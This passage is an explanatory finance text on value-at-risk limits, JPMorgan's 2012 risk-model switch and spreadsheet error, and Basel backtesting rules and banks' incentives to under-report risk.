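VaR can have this kind of persistent error after a long calm period. Suppose that a desk has a one-day 99% VaR limit of $100 million and that its returns follow a bell curve. Its VaR is then

VaR = 2.33 × σ × V

where σ is the measured daily volatility (the standard deviation of returns) and V is the size of the position.

| Situation | Measured volatility | Position | VaR |
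|---|---|---|---|
| Desk at its limit | 2% | $2.15 billion | $100 million |
| Markets calm down | 1% | $2.15 billion | $50 million |
| Desk fills its limit again | 1% | $4.29 billion | $100 million |
| Volatility returns | 2% | $4.29 billion | $200 million |

The same limit allows twice the position after the calm year. When volatility returns, VaR is twice the limit and the desk has to sell half its position. Macrosynergy's *Risk (management) shocks* describes the same arithmetic for any institution with a fixed risk budget, and notes that the selling usually starts after prices have begun to fall.

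Measured risk also rises late. If the desk calculates volatility from the last 250 trading days, the data still include 200 calm days after 50 days of renewed turbulence. Measured volatility is then about 1.26% and VaR is $126 million, although a VaR based on current volatility would be $200 million. Banks have some choice over the length of the window. A shorter one would react sooner but also drop the last crisis sooner. Stressed VaR avoids the problem by keeping the turbulent days of a past crisis in the calculation.

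Lehman paid extra to move assets away around a known reporting date and took them back days later. This desk, by contrast, just drifts into a larger position because its limit allows it, and its staff may think they are taking the same risk as before. A supervisor can look for window dressing by comparing positions on reporting dates with those on other days. To detect drift, the supervisor has to compare VaR with a measure that does not depend on volatility, such as notional, which here rises from about 21 times the desk's VaR to about 43 times.

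A larger position in a calm market can be reasonable. If volatility has really halved, doubling the position leaves its day-to-day risk unchanged. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, found that banks and similar firms have higher leverage when their VaR is lower. Their explanation does not involve evasion. In their model, creditors limit a bank's leverage to keep its probability of failure constant, so the bank can borrow more when measured risk falls but must shrink substantially when it rises. The larger position is therefore safe only if the calm lasts or the bank can sell quickly when it ends.

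### When many banks sell at once

Selling quickly is harder when other banks have followed the same rule. Suppose ten banks each hold $4.29 billion of the same asset and every $10 billion of sales lowers its price by 5%. If one bank sells half its holding, the price falls by about 1%. If all ten do, they sell $21.5 billion and the price falls by nearly 11%. Each bank then loses about $230 million on the half it keeps, more than twice its VaR limit. VaR did not include this loss because the calm year contained no mass selling of this kind.

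The fall in price then enters the data used to measure volatility. If measured volatility rises to 3%, the limit allows each bank to hold only $1.43 billion. Each bank's remaining holding is now worth about $1.92 billion, so it has to sell another $490 million, which pushes the price down further. Each bank's sales reduce its own risk but increase the other banks' losses.

The same mechanism can reduce lending. Samiri (2024) explains that when a bank under a VaR constraint expects more borrowers to default, it may cut its leverage, so credit falls by more than the loss of equity alone would cause. For example, a bank with $10 billion of equity and leverage of 20 has $200 billion of assets. If it loses $2 billion, it has to cut its assets to $160 billion to keep the same leverage. If the risk per dollar of assets also doubles, its permitted leverage falls to 10 and it has to cut its assets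 to $80 billion.

A bank could avoid forced sales by letting desks exceed their limits in a crisis, but then the limits would not hold when losses are most likely. A cap on notional would instead restrict growth while markets are calm. With a cap of $3 billion, the desk in the example would have a VaR of $140 million when volatility returned, and would need to sell $850 million instead of $2.15 billion. The desk would also give up some profit in every calm year, including those that no crisis follows.

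## Changing the risk model instead of the positions: JPMorgan in 2012

A bank can also lower its value at risk (VaR) by replacing the model that calculates it. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) did this in January 2012, when its VaR was above its limit. The new model halved the VaR of the same positions. The portfolio that caused the breach kept growing and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

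The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case from emails, recorded phone calls and interviews. A JPMorgan Chase management task force also investigated, and the bank released its report in January 2013. That month, the bank accepted consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) over the losses.

### An order to cut risk-weighted assets

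The losses came from the CIO's Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which held credit derivatives. In most of these contracts, the seller insured the buyer against defaults by companies in an index, for a regular premium. The price of this insurance, called the credit spread, changes daily, which changes the value of existing contracts. At first the traders mainly bought insurance, so the portfolio would gain in a credit crisis, when much of the bank would be losing money. The portfolio's net notional, the face value left after offsetting positions cancel out, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

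In December 2011, the bank's management told the CIO to cut its risk-weighted assets (RWA) so that JPMorgan would need less regulatory capital. The obvious way was to close positions, but Bruno Iksil, the trader who ran the portfolio day to day, estimated in January that reducing all its positions would cost about $500 million.

His manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, had already sent a cheaper plan to Ina Drew, the head of the CIO. It projected a $13 billion cut in RWA, $7 billion of it from changes to risk models. At a required capital ratio of 8%, those changes would free $560 million of capital without the CIO selling any positions.

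The traders also planned to lower RWA by adding positions. They would sell insurance to offset the insurance they had bought. In an invented example, a desk has bought insurance whose value has a standard deviation of $10 million a day. It then sells insurance on a different index, with the same standard deviation. One position tends to gain when the other loses, so the standard deviation of the pair, in millions of dollars, is

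√(10² + 10² − 2ρ × 10 × 10)

where ρ is the correlation between the price movements of the two kinds of insurance.

| Positions | Face value, compared with the start | Risk if ρ is 0.9 | Risk if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| An equal amount of other insurance sold | 2 | $4.5 million | $10 million |
| Both enlarged to fill a risk budget of $10 million | 4.5 | $10 million | $22.4 million |

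If the model assumes a correlation of 0.9, selling more insurance cuts measured risk by more than half. The desk can then expand both sides until their combined face value is four and a half times the original and measured risk is back at its original level. But if the correlation drops to 0.5, the risk is more than twice the budget.

JPMorgan's traders had this kind of mismatch because they held insurance on risky companies and sold large amounts of insurance on an index of safer ones. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the strategy ended up increasing both the portfolio's size and its risk-weighted assets (RWA). It also turned the portfolio from a net buyer of insurance into a net seller, so it would no longer protect the bank in a credit crisis.

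Pressure to cut RWA eased early in the new year. On January 10, Drew told Martin-Artajo that the CIO might have a little more room on RWA and asked to review the plan with a view to maximizing profit. In the terms of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the multiplier on the RWA constraint had fallen, so profit counted for more. At the end of January, Iksil wrote that the growing notional was becoming "scary", although the portfolio's VaR was about to fall by half.

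### The January breach

In mid-January the CIO's VaR rose above its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million. The bank's written policy called for an immediate cut or an approved exception. John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, to raise the bankwide limit to $140 million until January 31, and Dimon agreed. Hogan mentioned in the request that the CIO had developed an improved VaR model and expected to have it approved by the end of the month. The bank was therefore planning to end the breach with the new model rather than a smaller portfolio.

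The Model Review Group, a team outside the CIO, had to approve the model. On January 23, the trader who supervised the model's developer emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation and quantitative research. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's report, which includes this email and the view that the pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

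By January 27, the CIO's VaR had reached $132 million, more than the normal limit for the entire bank. The new model put it at $66 million. The CIO went from $37 million over its limit to $29 million under it without closing a position.

The bank's notices to the OCC about the breaches included an estimate that the new model would lower the CIO's VaR by 44%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized the OCC for not following up.

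### A model made of spreadsheets

The new model had a reasonable purpose. The old one was linear, meaning that it treated a position's loss as proportional to the market move. If a position lost $1 million when credit spreads rose by 1%, the model calculated a loss of $10 million for a 10% rise. This is a poor approximation for some credit derivatives, especially tranches, whose losses can start suddenly. The new model recalculated the value of each position for each past market move. The bank also needed new models to comply with capital rules that were about to take effect.

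Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders, designed the VaR model. He had never built one before, according to the task force, and did not get all the help he asked for. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. The Model Review Group noticed that this process was error-prone but approved the model anyway and told the CIO to automate the process later. The reviewers also did very little backtesting, so they had almost no evidence of how the model's predictions compared with actual losses.

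Months later, the bank found an error in one of the formulas. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110:

| | Intended formula | Formula in the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 10 | 10 |
| Divided by | 105 (the average) | 210 (the sum) |
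| Measured move | 9.5% | 4.8% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every measured move was half its correct size, and so was measured volatility. For a portfolio whose value changes in proportion to rates, this halves VaR.

The new model cut the CIO's VaR in half, from about $132 million, but it is unknown how much of the reduction came from the formula error. The task force could not tell when the error had entered the spreadsheets or whether it affected every instrument, and it thought that changes in correlations would have offset part of the error's effect. Some of the reduction may also have been legitimate, because the new model treated tranches more accurately.

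### A $95 million limit in new units

The CIO's VaR limit stayed at $95 million after the switch. A limit and a measure work as a pair, so if the measure changes, the limit has to change too in order to allow the same positions:

new limit = old limit × (VaR under the new model ÷ VaR under the old model)

Scaling the $95 million limit by the ratio of the new VaR to the old gives 95 × 66/132 = $47.5 million for the CIO's January positions. The new VaR of $66 million would have exceeded that limit by 39%, the same percentage by which the old VaR of $132 million exceeded $95 million. Keeping the limit at $95 million had the same effect as doubling it to $190 million under the old model.

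CIO risk staff proposed a limit of $70 million, but the bank never adopted it. Even that limit would have been generous, because at the January ratio, $70 million under the new model corresponds to $140 million under the old one, slightly above the portfolio's existing VaR. It would have allowed the level of risk that caused the breach, although it would have left the CIO only $4 million of room to increase its VaR instead of $29 million.

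Managers usually choose a risk limit with the existing positions and their measured risk in mind, so a limit chosen under one model does not express a tolerance that holds under any other. If $95 million did represent the daily loss that managers were willing to risk, and the new model estimated that loss more accurately, the CIO should have been free to use the extra room. But managers who want to allow twice the position should decide so openly. At JPMorgan, adopting a better formula also doubled the position that the CIO could hold, and nobody had to approve the doubling itself.

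The traders used the room under the risk limit to expand the portfolio, whose net notional rose from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. On March 23, Drew ordered the traders to stop trading.

Evans, in *FRM Fun 10 (Mon)*, notes that JPMorgan first reported a first-quarter 2012 VaR of $67 million for the CIO and later restated it as $129 million under the old model. The first figure was almost the same as the previous quarter's $69 million, so investors who compared the two quarters would have concluded that little had changed. The bank's April earnings announcement did not disclose that the two figures came from different models. JPMorgan disclosed the change only on May 10, when it went back to the old model and announced the first losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, this raised concerns under securities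 law that the bank had not adequately disclosed its risks.

### Sorting trades between two capital models

CIO staff also looked for a way to lower the capital requirement by choosing which model to apply to each trade. New capital rules required two charges for credit positions. The comprehensive risk measure (CRM) applied to tranches and the contracts that hedged them, and the incremental risk charge (IRC) covered losses from defaults and downgrades on other credit positions. An index contract could fall under either charge, depending on whether the bank assigned it to the tranche book or a separate index book.

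In March 2012, Hagan emailed colleagues about "optimizing regulatory capital", proposing to split the portfolio between the two books to get the lowest total charge. A colleague from the bank's modeling group then cautioned him in a recorded phone call about describing the plan that way in writing.

Suppose a bank has a tranche with a CRM charge of $100 million and two index contracts. Contract 1 hedges the tranche, so it lowers the charge by $40 million if the bank assigns it to the tranche book, but it adds $30 million in the index book. Contract 2 adds $50 million in the tranche book and $20 million in the index book.

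| Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| Index book | Tranche book | $180 million |
| Index book | Index book | $150 million |
| Tranche book | Tranche book | $110 million |
| Tranche book | Index book | $80 million |

The bank holds the same three positions in every row and would lose the same amount in a crisis, but the highest charge is more than twice the lowest.

The bank has to assign each contract to a book, and the assignment with the lowest charge can be correct. Contract 1 hedges the tranche, so it belongs in the tranche book under any sensible reading of the rules. The problem arises when the bank sorts contracts by their charge rather than by what they do. Contract 2 may hedge the tranche imperfectly, and its higher CRM charge may be justified.

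Sorting by charge also exploits random errors, even if both models are right on average. Suppose a bank has 100 trades that should each have a charge of $1 million, and the total charge is the sum of the individual charges. Each model's estimate for each trade has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $0.2 million. Either model alone would give a total of about $100 million, because the errors would mostly cancel out. But the lower of the two estimates for a trade is on average about $0.11 million too low, so if the bank always picks the lower one, the total is only about $89 million. This is the optimizer's curse, with the bias coming from how the bank chooses models rather than positions.

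A bank could avoid this by writing down a rule for assigning trades before it knows the charges, and by forbidding later transfers between the books. If it can re-sort the portfolio whenever the estimates change, it can exploit new errors each time.

### Measures that gave a warning

Five kinds of limit or warning level, including VaR, covered the portfolio, and the traders breached all five. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches between January 1 and April 30, 2012.

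The most striking warning came from the CRM, an estimate of the loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. In early March, staff received a figure of $6.3 billion, based on the portfolio's February positions. Peter Weiland, the CIO's senior market risk officer, wrote that the new CRM numbers looked like "garbage" because they were two to three times higher than earlier ones.

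The head of the bank's modeling group, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, told the CIO that the portfolio had sold an additional $33 billion of insurance, by notional, between January and February. A charge of about 10% on that amount came to roughly $3 billion, which accounted for the increase. CIO staff could have checked this against their own trading records, but the traders disputed the group's figures instead.

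The eventual loss was almost equal to the CRM's $6.3 billion estimate, but the CRM was probably too low as well. If it was accurate, JPMorgan suffered a once-in-a-thousand-years loss within months of the calculation. The CRM was still useful because it rose sharply as the portfolio grew, which was reason enough to investigate.

As its positions grew, the CIO exceeded its credit-spread limit even earlier, in early January. The limit capped the amount the CIO would lose if all credit spreads moved by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) at $5 million. By mid-April, that potential loss was more than ten times the limit. Routine risk reports showed the breach throughout this period.

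Weiland responded in February that adding up one-basis-point sensitivities across very different instruments was not informative. He planned to rely on other limits until the CIO had a better measure. He had a point, because the measure can miss a large exposure. Suppose that a desk gains $1 million for each basis point that risky companies' spreads rise and loses $1 million for each basis point that safer companies' spreads rise. The measure nets these to zero. But if spreads of 600 and 100 basis points both rise by 10%, the desk gains $60 million on the first and loses $10 million on the second, for a net gain of $50 million.

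The CIO also had a measure that assumed a proportional move of 10% in every spread, which avoids this problem. The traders breached the limit on that measure too, in March. A flawed measure is a good reason to replace a limit, but the CIO kept adding positions while the replacement was pending.

### Did the old model overstate risk?

The case for the new model was that the old one was too conservative. Hagan's manager held this view, according to the task force, and the old model's linear method gave some support to it. If the old model overstated risk by half, the January breach was a false alarm, and the new model corrected the error.

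The two models' later results are hard to reconcile with a simple correction. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained both sets of figures:

| | January 27 | April 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR under the old model | $132 million | $192 million | +45% |
| VaR under the new model | $66 million | $68 million | +3% |
| New figure as a share of the old | 50% | 35% | |

The traders' purchases and the market moves of those ten weeks added $60 million to VaR under the old model and $2 million under the new one, while the portfolio's net notional grew severalfold. If the old model's VaR had simply been double the correct figure, the new VaR would have risen to $96 million in April, just over the $95 million limit.

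The growing gap is what one would expect if traders add the positions that a model under-measures most, but it does not prove that these traders chose positions this way. VaR figures for separate positions generally do not sum to the VaR of the whole portfolio, and the offsetting trades may have had low VaR only because they looked like good hedges under the new model.

Actual losses provide a second test. On April 10, the first trading day after newspapers reported on the "London Whale", as other traders called Iksil, CIO staff estimated the day's loss at $6 million, then raised the estimate to about $400 million roughly 90 minutes later. The revised figure was 5.9 times the April 6 VaR under the new model and 2.1 times the VaR under the old one. If losses followed a bell curve, a loss of 2.1 times a 95% VaR would occur on about one day in 3,000, and a loss of 5.9 times VaR would practically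 never occur.

The loss on this day makes both models' errors look larger than they were, because some of it had built up earlier. Since late January, the traders had valued many of their positions at the favorable end of the range of market prices instead of near the middle. In one of their own spreadsheets, the cumulative difference had reached $432 million by March 16. In July, JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results and lowered the portfolio's value by $660 million.

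The second quarter as a whole is a fairer comparison, because JPMorgan's restatement moved the hidden losses back into the first quarter. The portfolio lost $4.4 billion in those 63 trading days. Multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of 63, about 7.9, gives a rough 95% VaR for the whole quarter:

| | One-day VaR on April 6 | Rough VaR for the quarter | Actual loss as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
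| Old model | $192 million | $1.5 billion | 2.9 |
| New model | $68 million | $540 million | 8.1 |

On this evidence, the old model understated the risk of the April portfolio too. It could still have overstated the risk of the smaller January portfolio, since the traders added many positions after January. People study this case because it ended in a huge loss, so even a good model would look bad in it. Hindsight affects the comparison between the two models less, and the new model was much less accurate than the old one.

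Both models may have failed because the position had become too large to sell. VaR is calculated from ordinary daily price moves, so it assumes that a bank can sell without affecting the market. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* describes Iksil's bets as so big that they moved markets. Once other traders knew that JPMorgan could not get out, they could wait for it to sell or trade against it. A measure of the portfolio's size relative to daily trading volume would have shown this danger, as a cap on notional would have at UBS.

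### Accident and intent

Evans cites the commentator Colin Lokey, who argued that JPMorgan changed the model precisely to make room for riskier positions. His argument has some support in the December plan, which relied on savings from model changes that the reviewers had not yet approved, and in the pressure on the reviewers while the limit was in breach.

The arithmetic error looks more like an accident. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) calls spreadsheet errors very common, since users can mistype data, enter a wrong formula or add mistakes when they combine files. Someone trying to halve VaR on purpose would also have had safer methods than a formula any careful reader could recognize as wrong. The managers may have wanted the new model because it lowered VaR, and Hagan may still have tried to build it correctly.

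Even unintentional errors can bias a risk model if people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose that half of all spreadsheet errors double VaR and the rest halve it. Staff find 90% of the errors that double VaR, because they investigate the limit breaches these cause. They find only 10% of the errors that halve it, because nobody complains about a low number. Of the errors that remain, 90% understate risk.

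In rough outline, when VaR unexpectedly fell by half in early 2012, CIO staff welcomed the result and started using it at once. But they called the CRM garbage and disputed the data behind it when it unexpectedly rose to two or three times its earlier level.

### Four separate failures

The traders who had breached their limit had a say in the design of the new risk measure and the timing of its review. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website, argues that the bank's review considered whether the new model was defensible but gave too little weight to how it would make the unit proposing it look less risky. Separate approval did not solve this, since the Model Review Group was outside the CIO and apparently still hurried. The bank could have barred a unit from changing its model while over its limit, or let the risk department set the timetable. Neither rule would have prevented the spreadsheet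 error, but either would have removed the rush that made reviewers more likely to tolerate an error-prone process.

JPMorgan did not run the old and new models in parallel. It could have kept both in use for several months and applied the limit to whichever figure was higher. The CIO would then have remained in breach at $132 million and had to cut its positions by about 28% to get back to $95 million. By April, the gap between the two models' figures, $192 million and $68 million, would have been an obvious reason to examine the new model. This would have taken little extra work, because the old model was already running. But a parallel run helps only to the extent that one of the models is right, and neither came close to predicting the second-quarter losses.

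Cutting the limit to $47.5 million to match the new model would have kept the CIO in breach even without the old model. It would not have fully replaced running both models in parallel, because the ratio between their VaR figures changed with the portfolio. On April 6, the new VaR of $68 million would have been 43% over the rescaled limit, while the old VaR of $192 million was 102% over the original one. A single conversion therefore becomes less reliable as traders move into positions to which the new model assigns less risk than the old one.

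**Breaches without consequence.** The other three remedies would have kept the VaR breach visible, but the traders exceeded the credit-spread limit for months even though that breach was visible. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter as poor. A stricter rule could have required approval from someone outside the CIO for any trade that increased a measure already over its limit. The credit-spread limit alone would then have restricted the portfolio's growth from early January, whichever VaR model the bank used. Traders would still have needed exceptions for trades that raised the measure but reduced overall risk, so the person granting exceptions would have had to be able to refuse.

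JPMorgan kept revising its VaR measure after the losses. According to Better Markets, it used at least four VaR models for these credit derivatives between January 2012 and April 2013. The bank said the latest change had an insignificant effect on average VaR. Outsiders can check such a claim only if the bank publishes the old and new models' figures for the same positions whenever it switches.

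## Backtesting: checking the risk number against later losses

JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new value-at-risk (VaR) model after very little backtesting. Backtesting means counting exceptions, the days when the loss exceeds VaR. Since the late 1990s, regulators have required it of banks that calculate capital with their own models. It reliably catches a model that halves VaR, but it often misses smaller errors and dangers that have not yet caused a loss.

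### The 1996 procedure

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the test. Each day the bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its trading result. Every quarter it counts the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded VaR, over the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The count determines a multiplier, and the bank's capital requirement for market risk is roughly that multiplier times its ten-day VaR.

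| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now "amber") | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Committee wanted each increase to be about large enough to correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a bell curve, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, so correcting the error means raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4 (3 × 1.14).

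In the yellow zone, the supervisor should raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. A bank might argue that markets were unusually volatile, which nearly any model would have missed. Its case is weaker if the exceptions came from a basic mistake, such as dividing by 250 instead of 225. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic. The Committee allowed an exemption when a sudden change in markets causes many exceptions at once, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

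### The current rules

The multiplier now applies to a capital measure based on expected shortfall (ES), although the test still counts exceptions to VaR. In the new rules, the Committee halved the penalties, which Sizova (2021) criticizes in *Banks' Next Top Model*, but it also halved the base multiplier, so ten exceptions still raise the multiplied part of the requirement by a third.

The Basel Committee also closed some loopholes. In 1996 it had warned that fee income could hide trading losses. If a bank has a VaR of $10 million and earns $3 million a day in fees, a trading loss of $12 million looks like a loss of $9 million, which doesn't count as an exception. Banks must now leave fees out. They must also count exceptions in two ways, using the actual result and the result the previous evening's positions would have had without any new trades. The higher count applies. A day with no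 VaR figure counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid one by failing to produce a figure.

Each trading desk now has to pass its own tests. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, must calculate its capital with the standardized formula.

These tests affect only banks that still use their own models for capital. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that UBS and Bank of Montreal chose the standardized approach under the new rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk managers expect a planned reform to increase the use of models only slightly.

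### How often the test is wrong

Suppose that each day has the same probability p of an exception, whatever happened on other days. The number of exceptions in 250 days then follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly x exceptions) = C(250, x) pˣ (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ˣ

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. The Committee published these probabilities for several values of p. The table below adds how far VaR would have to be below its correct value to produce each p, if losses follow a bell curve.

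| Reported VaR as a share of the correct figure | Days covered | Exceptions expected | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 88% | 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 81% | 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 71% | 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |
| 50% | 88% | 31 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

A correct model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year, and a model that covers only 98% of days has a 44% chance of staying in it. Moving the boundary reduces one of these errors but increases the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of correct models would reach it, but 76% of models with 98% coverage would stay green. Because of this tradeoff, the Committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark.

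More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a correct model would average 10 exceptions, and a 98% model would average 20. If models failed at 15 or more exceptions, about 8% of correct models would fail and about 10% of the 98% models would pass. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank will probably have changed its positions and its model.

The test is much better at catching large errors. For a 95% VaR like the one JPMorgan reported, halving a correct figure would produce about 51 exceptions a year instead of 12.5. A proper backtest could therefore have exposed an error of this size before the bank adopted the new model.

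### What the count leaves out

With a VaR of $100 million, a loss of $101 million and a loss of $5 billion each count as one exception. The Basel Committee told supervisors in 1996 to worry more about losses far above VaR, but the size of a loss does not affect the zone.

A bank can exploit this by concentrating its losses in the 1% of days when losses are allowed to exceed VaR. The bank in the earlier option example had a VaR of $5 million and a 0.8% chance of losing $35 million. If it held that position every day, it would expect two exceptions a year and have a 95% chance of staying in the green zone, compared with 89% for a bank with exactly a 1% chance of exceeding VaR each day. A contract with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each day would produce no exceptions in 97.5% of years.

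Testing the whole bank can also hide a bad model on one desk. Suppose the daily results of a small desk and the rest of the bank are independent, with standard deviations of $10 million and $50 million. If the model understates the small desk's risk by half, the bank's total VaR is only 1.5% too low, and the expected number of exceptions rises from 2.5 to 2.7. Tested alone, the desk would have about 31 exceptions, but ordinary gains elsewhere usually offset its losses.

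Testing each desk solves this problem for large errors, but the cutoff is lenient. A desk whose VaR is 29% too low has a 52% chance of passing the 99% test, which allows up to 12 exceptions, and it would rarely fail the second test, at 97.5%.

Exception counts are also reliable only if daily results are reported honestly. A loss that traders hide, as JPMorgan's traders did in 2012, can't cause an exception. The current rules require banks to backtest with the same pricing models that produce their reported profits, so a valuation that makes profits look better would also make the backtest look better.

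Finally, a model can pass because the danger has not yet appeared. A VaR based on a calm year may be correct every day and produce the expected 2.5 exceptions while the desk doubles its position. If volatility then doubles, losses exceed VaR on about one day in eight, and the desk reaches the yellow zone within about two months, after it has already taken the losses.

### Tests that use more than the count

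Paul Kupiec's test of 1995 asks whether the share of days with exceptions is too far from the target. It compares the likelihood of the data under the observed rate, x/n, with the likelihood under the target rate p:

LR = 2 ln [ (x/n)ˣ (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ ÷ (pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ) ]

A value above 3.84 is evidence against the model at the usual 5% level. For 250 days and a 99% VaR, the test rejects a model with no exceptions or with at least seven. It is no better than the Basel zones at detecting a model whose VaR actually covers only 98% of days, because it uses the same few exceptions.

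Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test also checks the timing of exceptions. If a model adjusts properly to new conditions, an exception today should not make one tomorrow more likely. The test compares the exception rate on days that follow an exception with the rate on other days. Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, which puts it in the green zone. The test statistic is about 0.1 if they are far apart and about 23 if they fall on four consecutive days, against the same cutoff of 3.84. Such a cluster suggests that VaR rose too slowly when markets became turbulent, and a bank may not have time to replace its capital between the losses. But this form of the test compares each day only with the day before, so it can miss exceptions that fall on every second day.

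To test ES, a supervisor has to consider the size of the losses. In 2014, Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed adding up the losses on exception days, each divided by that day's ES, and dividing the total by the expected number of exceptions. The result should average 1. At 97.5% confidence, the expected number over 250 days is 6.25. Six losses equal to ES give 6 ÷ 6.25 = 0.96. If one of the six is ten times ES, the result is 15 ÷ 6.25 = 2.4. If losses follow a bell curve, a correct model gives a result above about 1.7 in only one year in twenty, so the single large loss would be enough to reject the model, but only after it had happened.

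Other tests use the results from every day, including days with no exception. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* lists tests of a model's whole forecast distribution among the methods available to regulators. If the model is right, about a tenth of the actual results should fall in each tenth of that distribution. But most of the 250 results come from ordinary days and provide little information about the tail.

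The Basel Committee now requires a related check on each desk, called profit and loss attribution. The bank compares the desk's daily profit or loss as calculated by its risk model with the figure from the bank's main pricing systems. The rank correlation between the two series must be at least 0.7, and their distributions must be similar. The check can reveal that the model omits a source of risk even if the desk never has a large loss, provided that the omitted risk affects prices during the year.

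### A penalty that arrives later

Because banks report their own VaR, the multiplier is also meant to discourage them from understating it. A bank that under-reports benefits immediately but is penalized only after enough exceptions. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, argue that this delay matters most to a bank that is short of capital.

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million and its multiplier starts at 3. The table shows its capital requirement under the 1996 rules if it always reports the same share of its true VaR, has the expected number of exceptions and faces no other penalty.

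| Share of VaR reported | Requirement in first year | Exceptions expected | New multiplier | Requirement in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million | 2.5 | 3.00 | $300 million |
| 80% | $240 million | 8 | 3.75 | $300 million |
| 70% | $210 million | 13 | 4.00 | $280 million |
| 50% | $150 million | 31 | 4.00 | $200 million |

A bank that reports 80% of its risk saves $60 million of capital in the first year and afterward needs as much as an honest bank. If it becomes honest in the second year, it needs $375 million, which is $75 million more than an honest bank, until the exceptions drop out of the count. The early saving may still be worthwhile if the bank would otherwise have to sell new shares at a very low price. Begley and colleagues add that markets may recover before the penalty applies, or the bank may be lucky and have few exceptions. The incentive to underreport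 is weaker if managers expect the capital shortage to last or think detection is very likely.

The table also shows that the multiplier alone can't deter a bank from greatly understating its VaR. The multiplier can rise by at most a third, so a bank that reports less than three quarters of its VaR needs less capital than an honest bank, even once it is in the red zone. To deter this, the supervisor has to be willing to order changes to the model or withdraw permission to use it. *Testing backtesting* (Lucas, 1998) models the Basel penalties, finds that banks generally have a strong incentive to understate VaR, and concludes that the penalties should be substantially higher.

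The multiplier may affect only part of a bank's requirement. Risk.net's *Last orders at the VAR* reports that BNP Paribas had a multiplier of 3.75 after eight exceptions, but warns against overstating the consequences of exceptions because U.S. market risk requirements had five other components.

### An optimizer that solves the Basel penalty

*Optimal Value-at-Risk Disclosure* (Seixas and Barbosa, 2019) calculates the reporting strategy that minimizes a bank's present and future capital charges. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process in which the state is the number of days until the next review, the current multiplier and the number of exceptions so far. Each day the bank chooses what percentage of its VaR to report, from 0.1% to 300%. An 11th exception carries an enormous penalty, which represents losing the right to use its VaR model.

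A bank with no more than two exceptions so far reports 90% to 93% of its VaR at the start of the year and only 33.6% on the last day, when one more exception can't push it out of the green zone. A bank with four exceptions reports up to 110% near the end of the year, because a fifth would raise its multiplier. In simulations, this strategy lowered capital charges by an average of 4.3% compared with honest reporting.

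The saving is small because the catastrophic penalty keeps the bank from underreporting VaR further. It also depends on assumptions that favor the bank. Seixas and Barbosa assume that the bank knows its volatility exactly and that the exception count returns to zero after each annual review. The Basel rules use a rolling 12-month window, checked every quarter, so an exception on the last day before one review still counts at the next three. This removes much of the reason to report a third of VaR on that day.

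### When a penalty induces honest reports

Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, are more optimistic. In their model, a bank chooses both its positions and the VaR it reports, and the supervisor can't observe the bank's true risk. A low report reduces the capital requirement now, but exceptions raise the multiplier later. Each exception also brings an immediate fine proportional to the loss in excess of the reported VaR.

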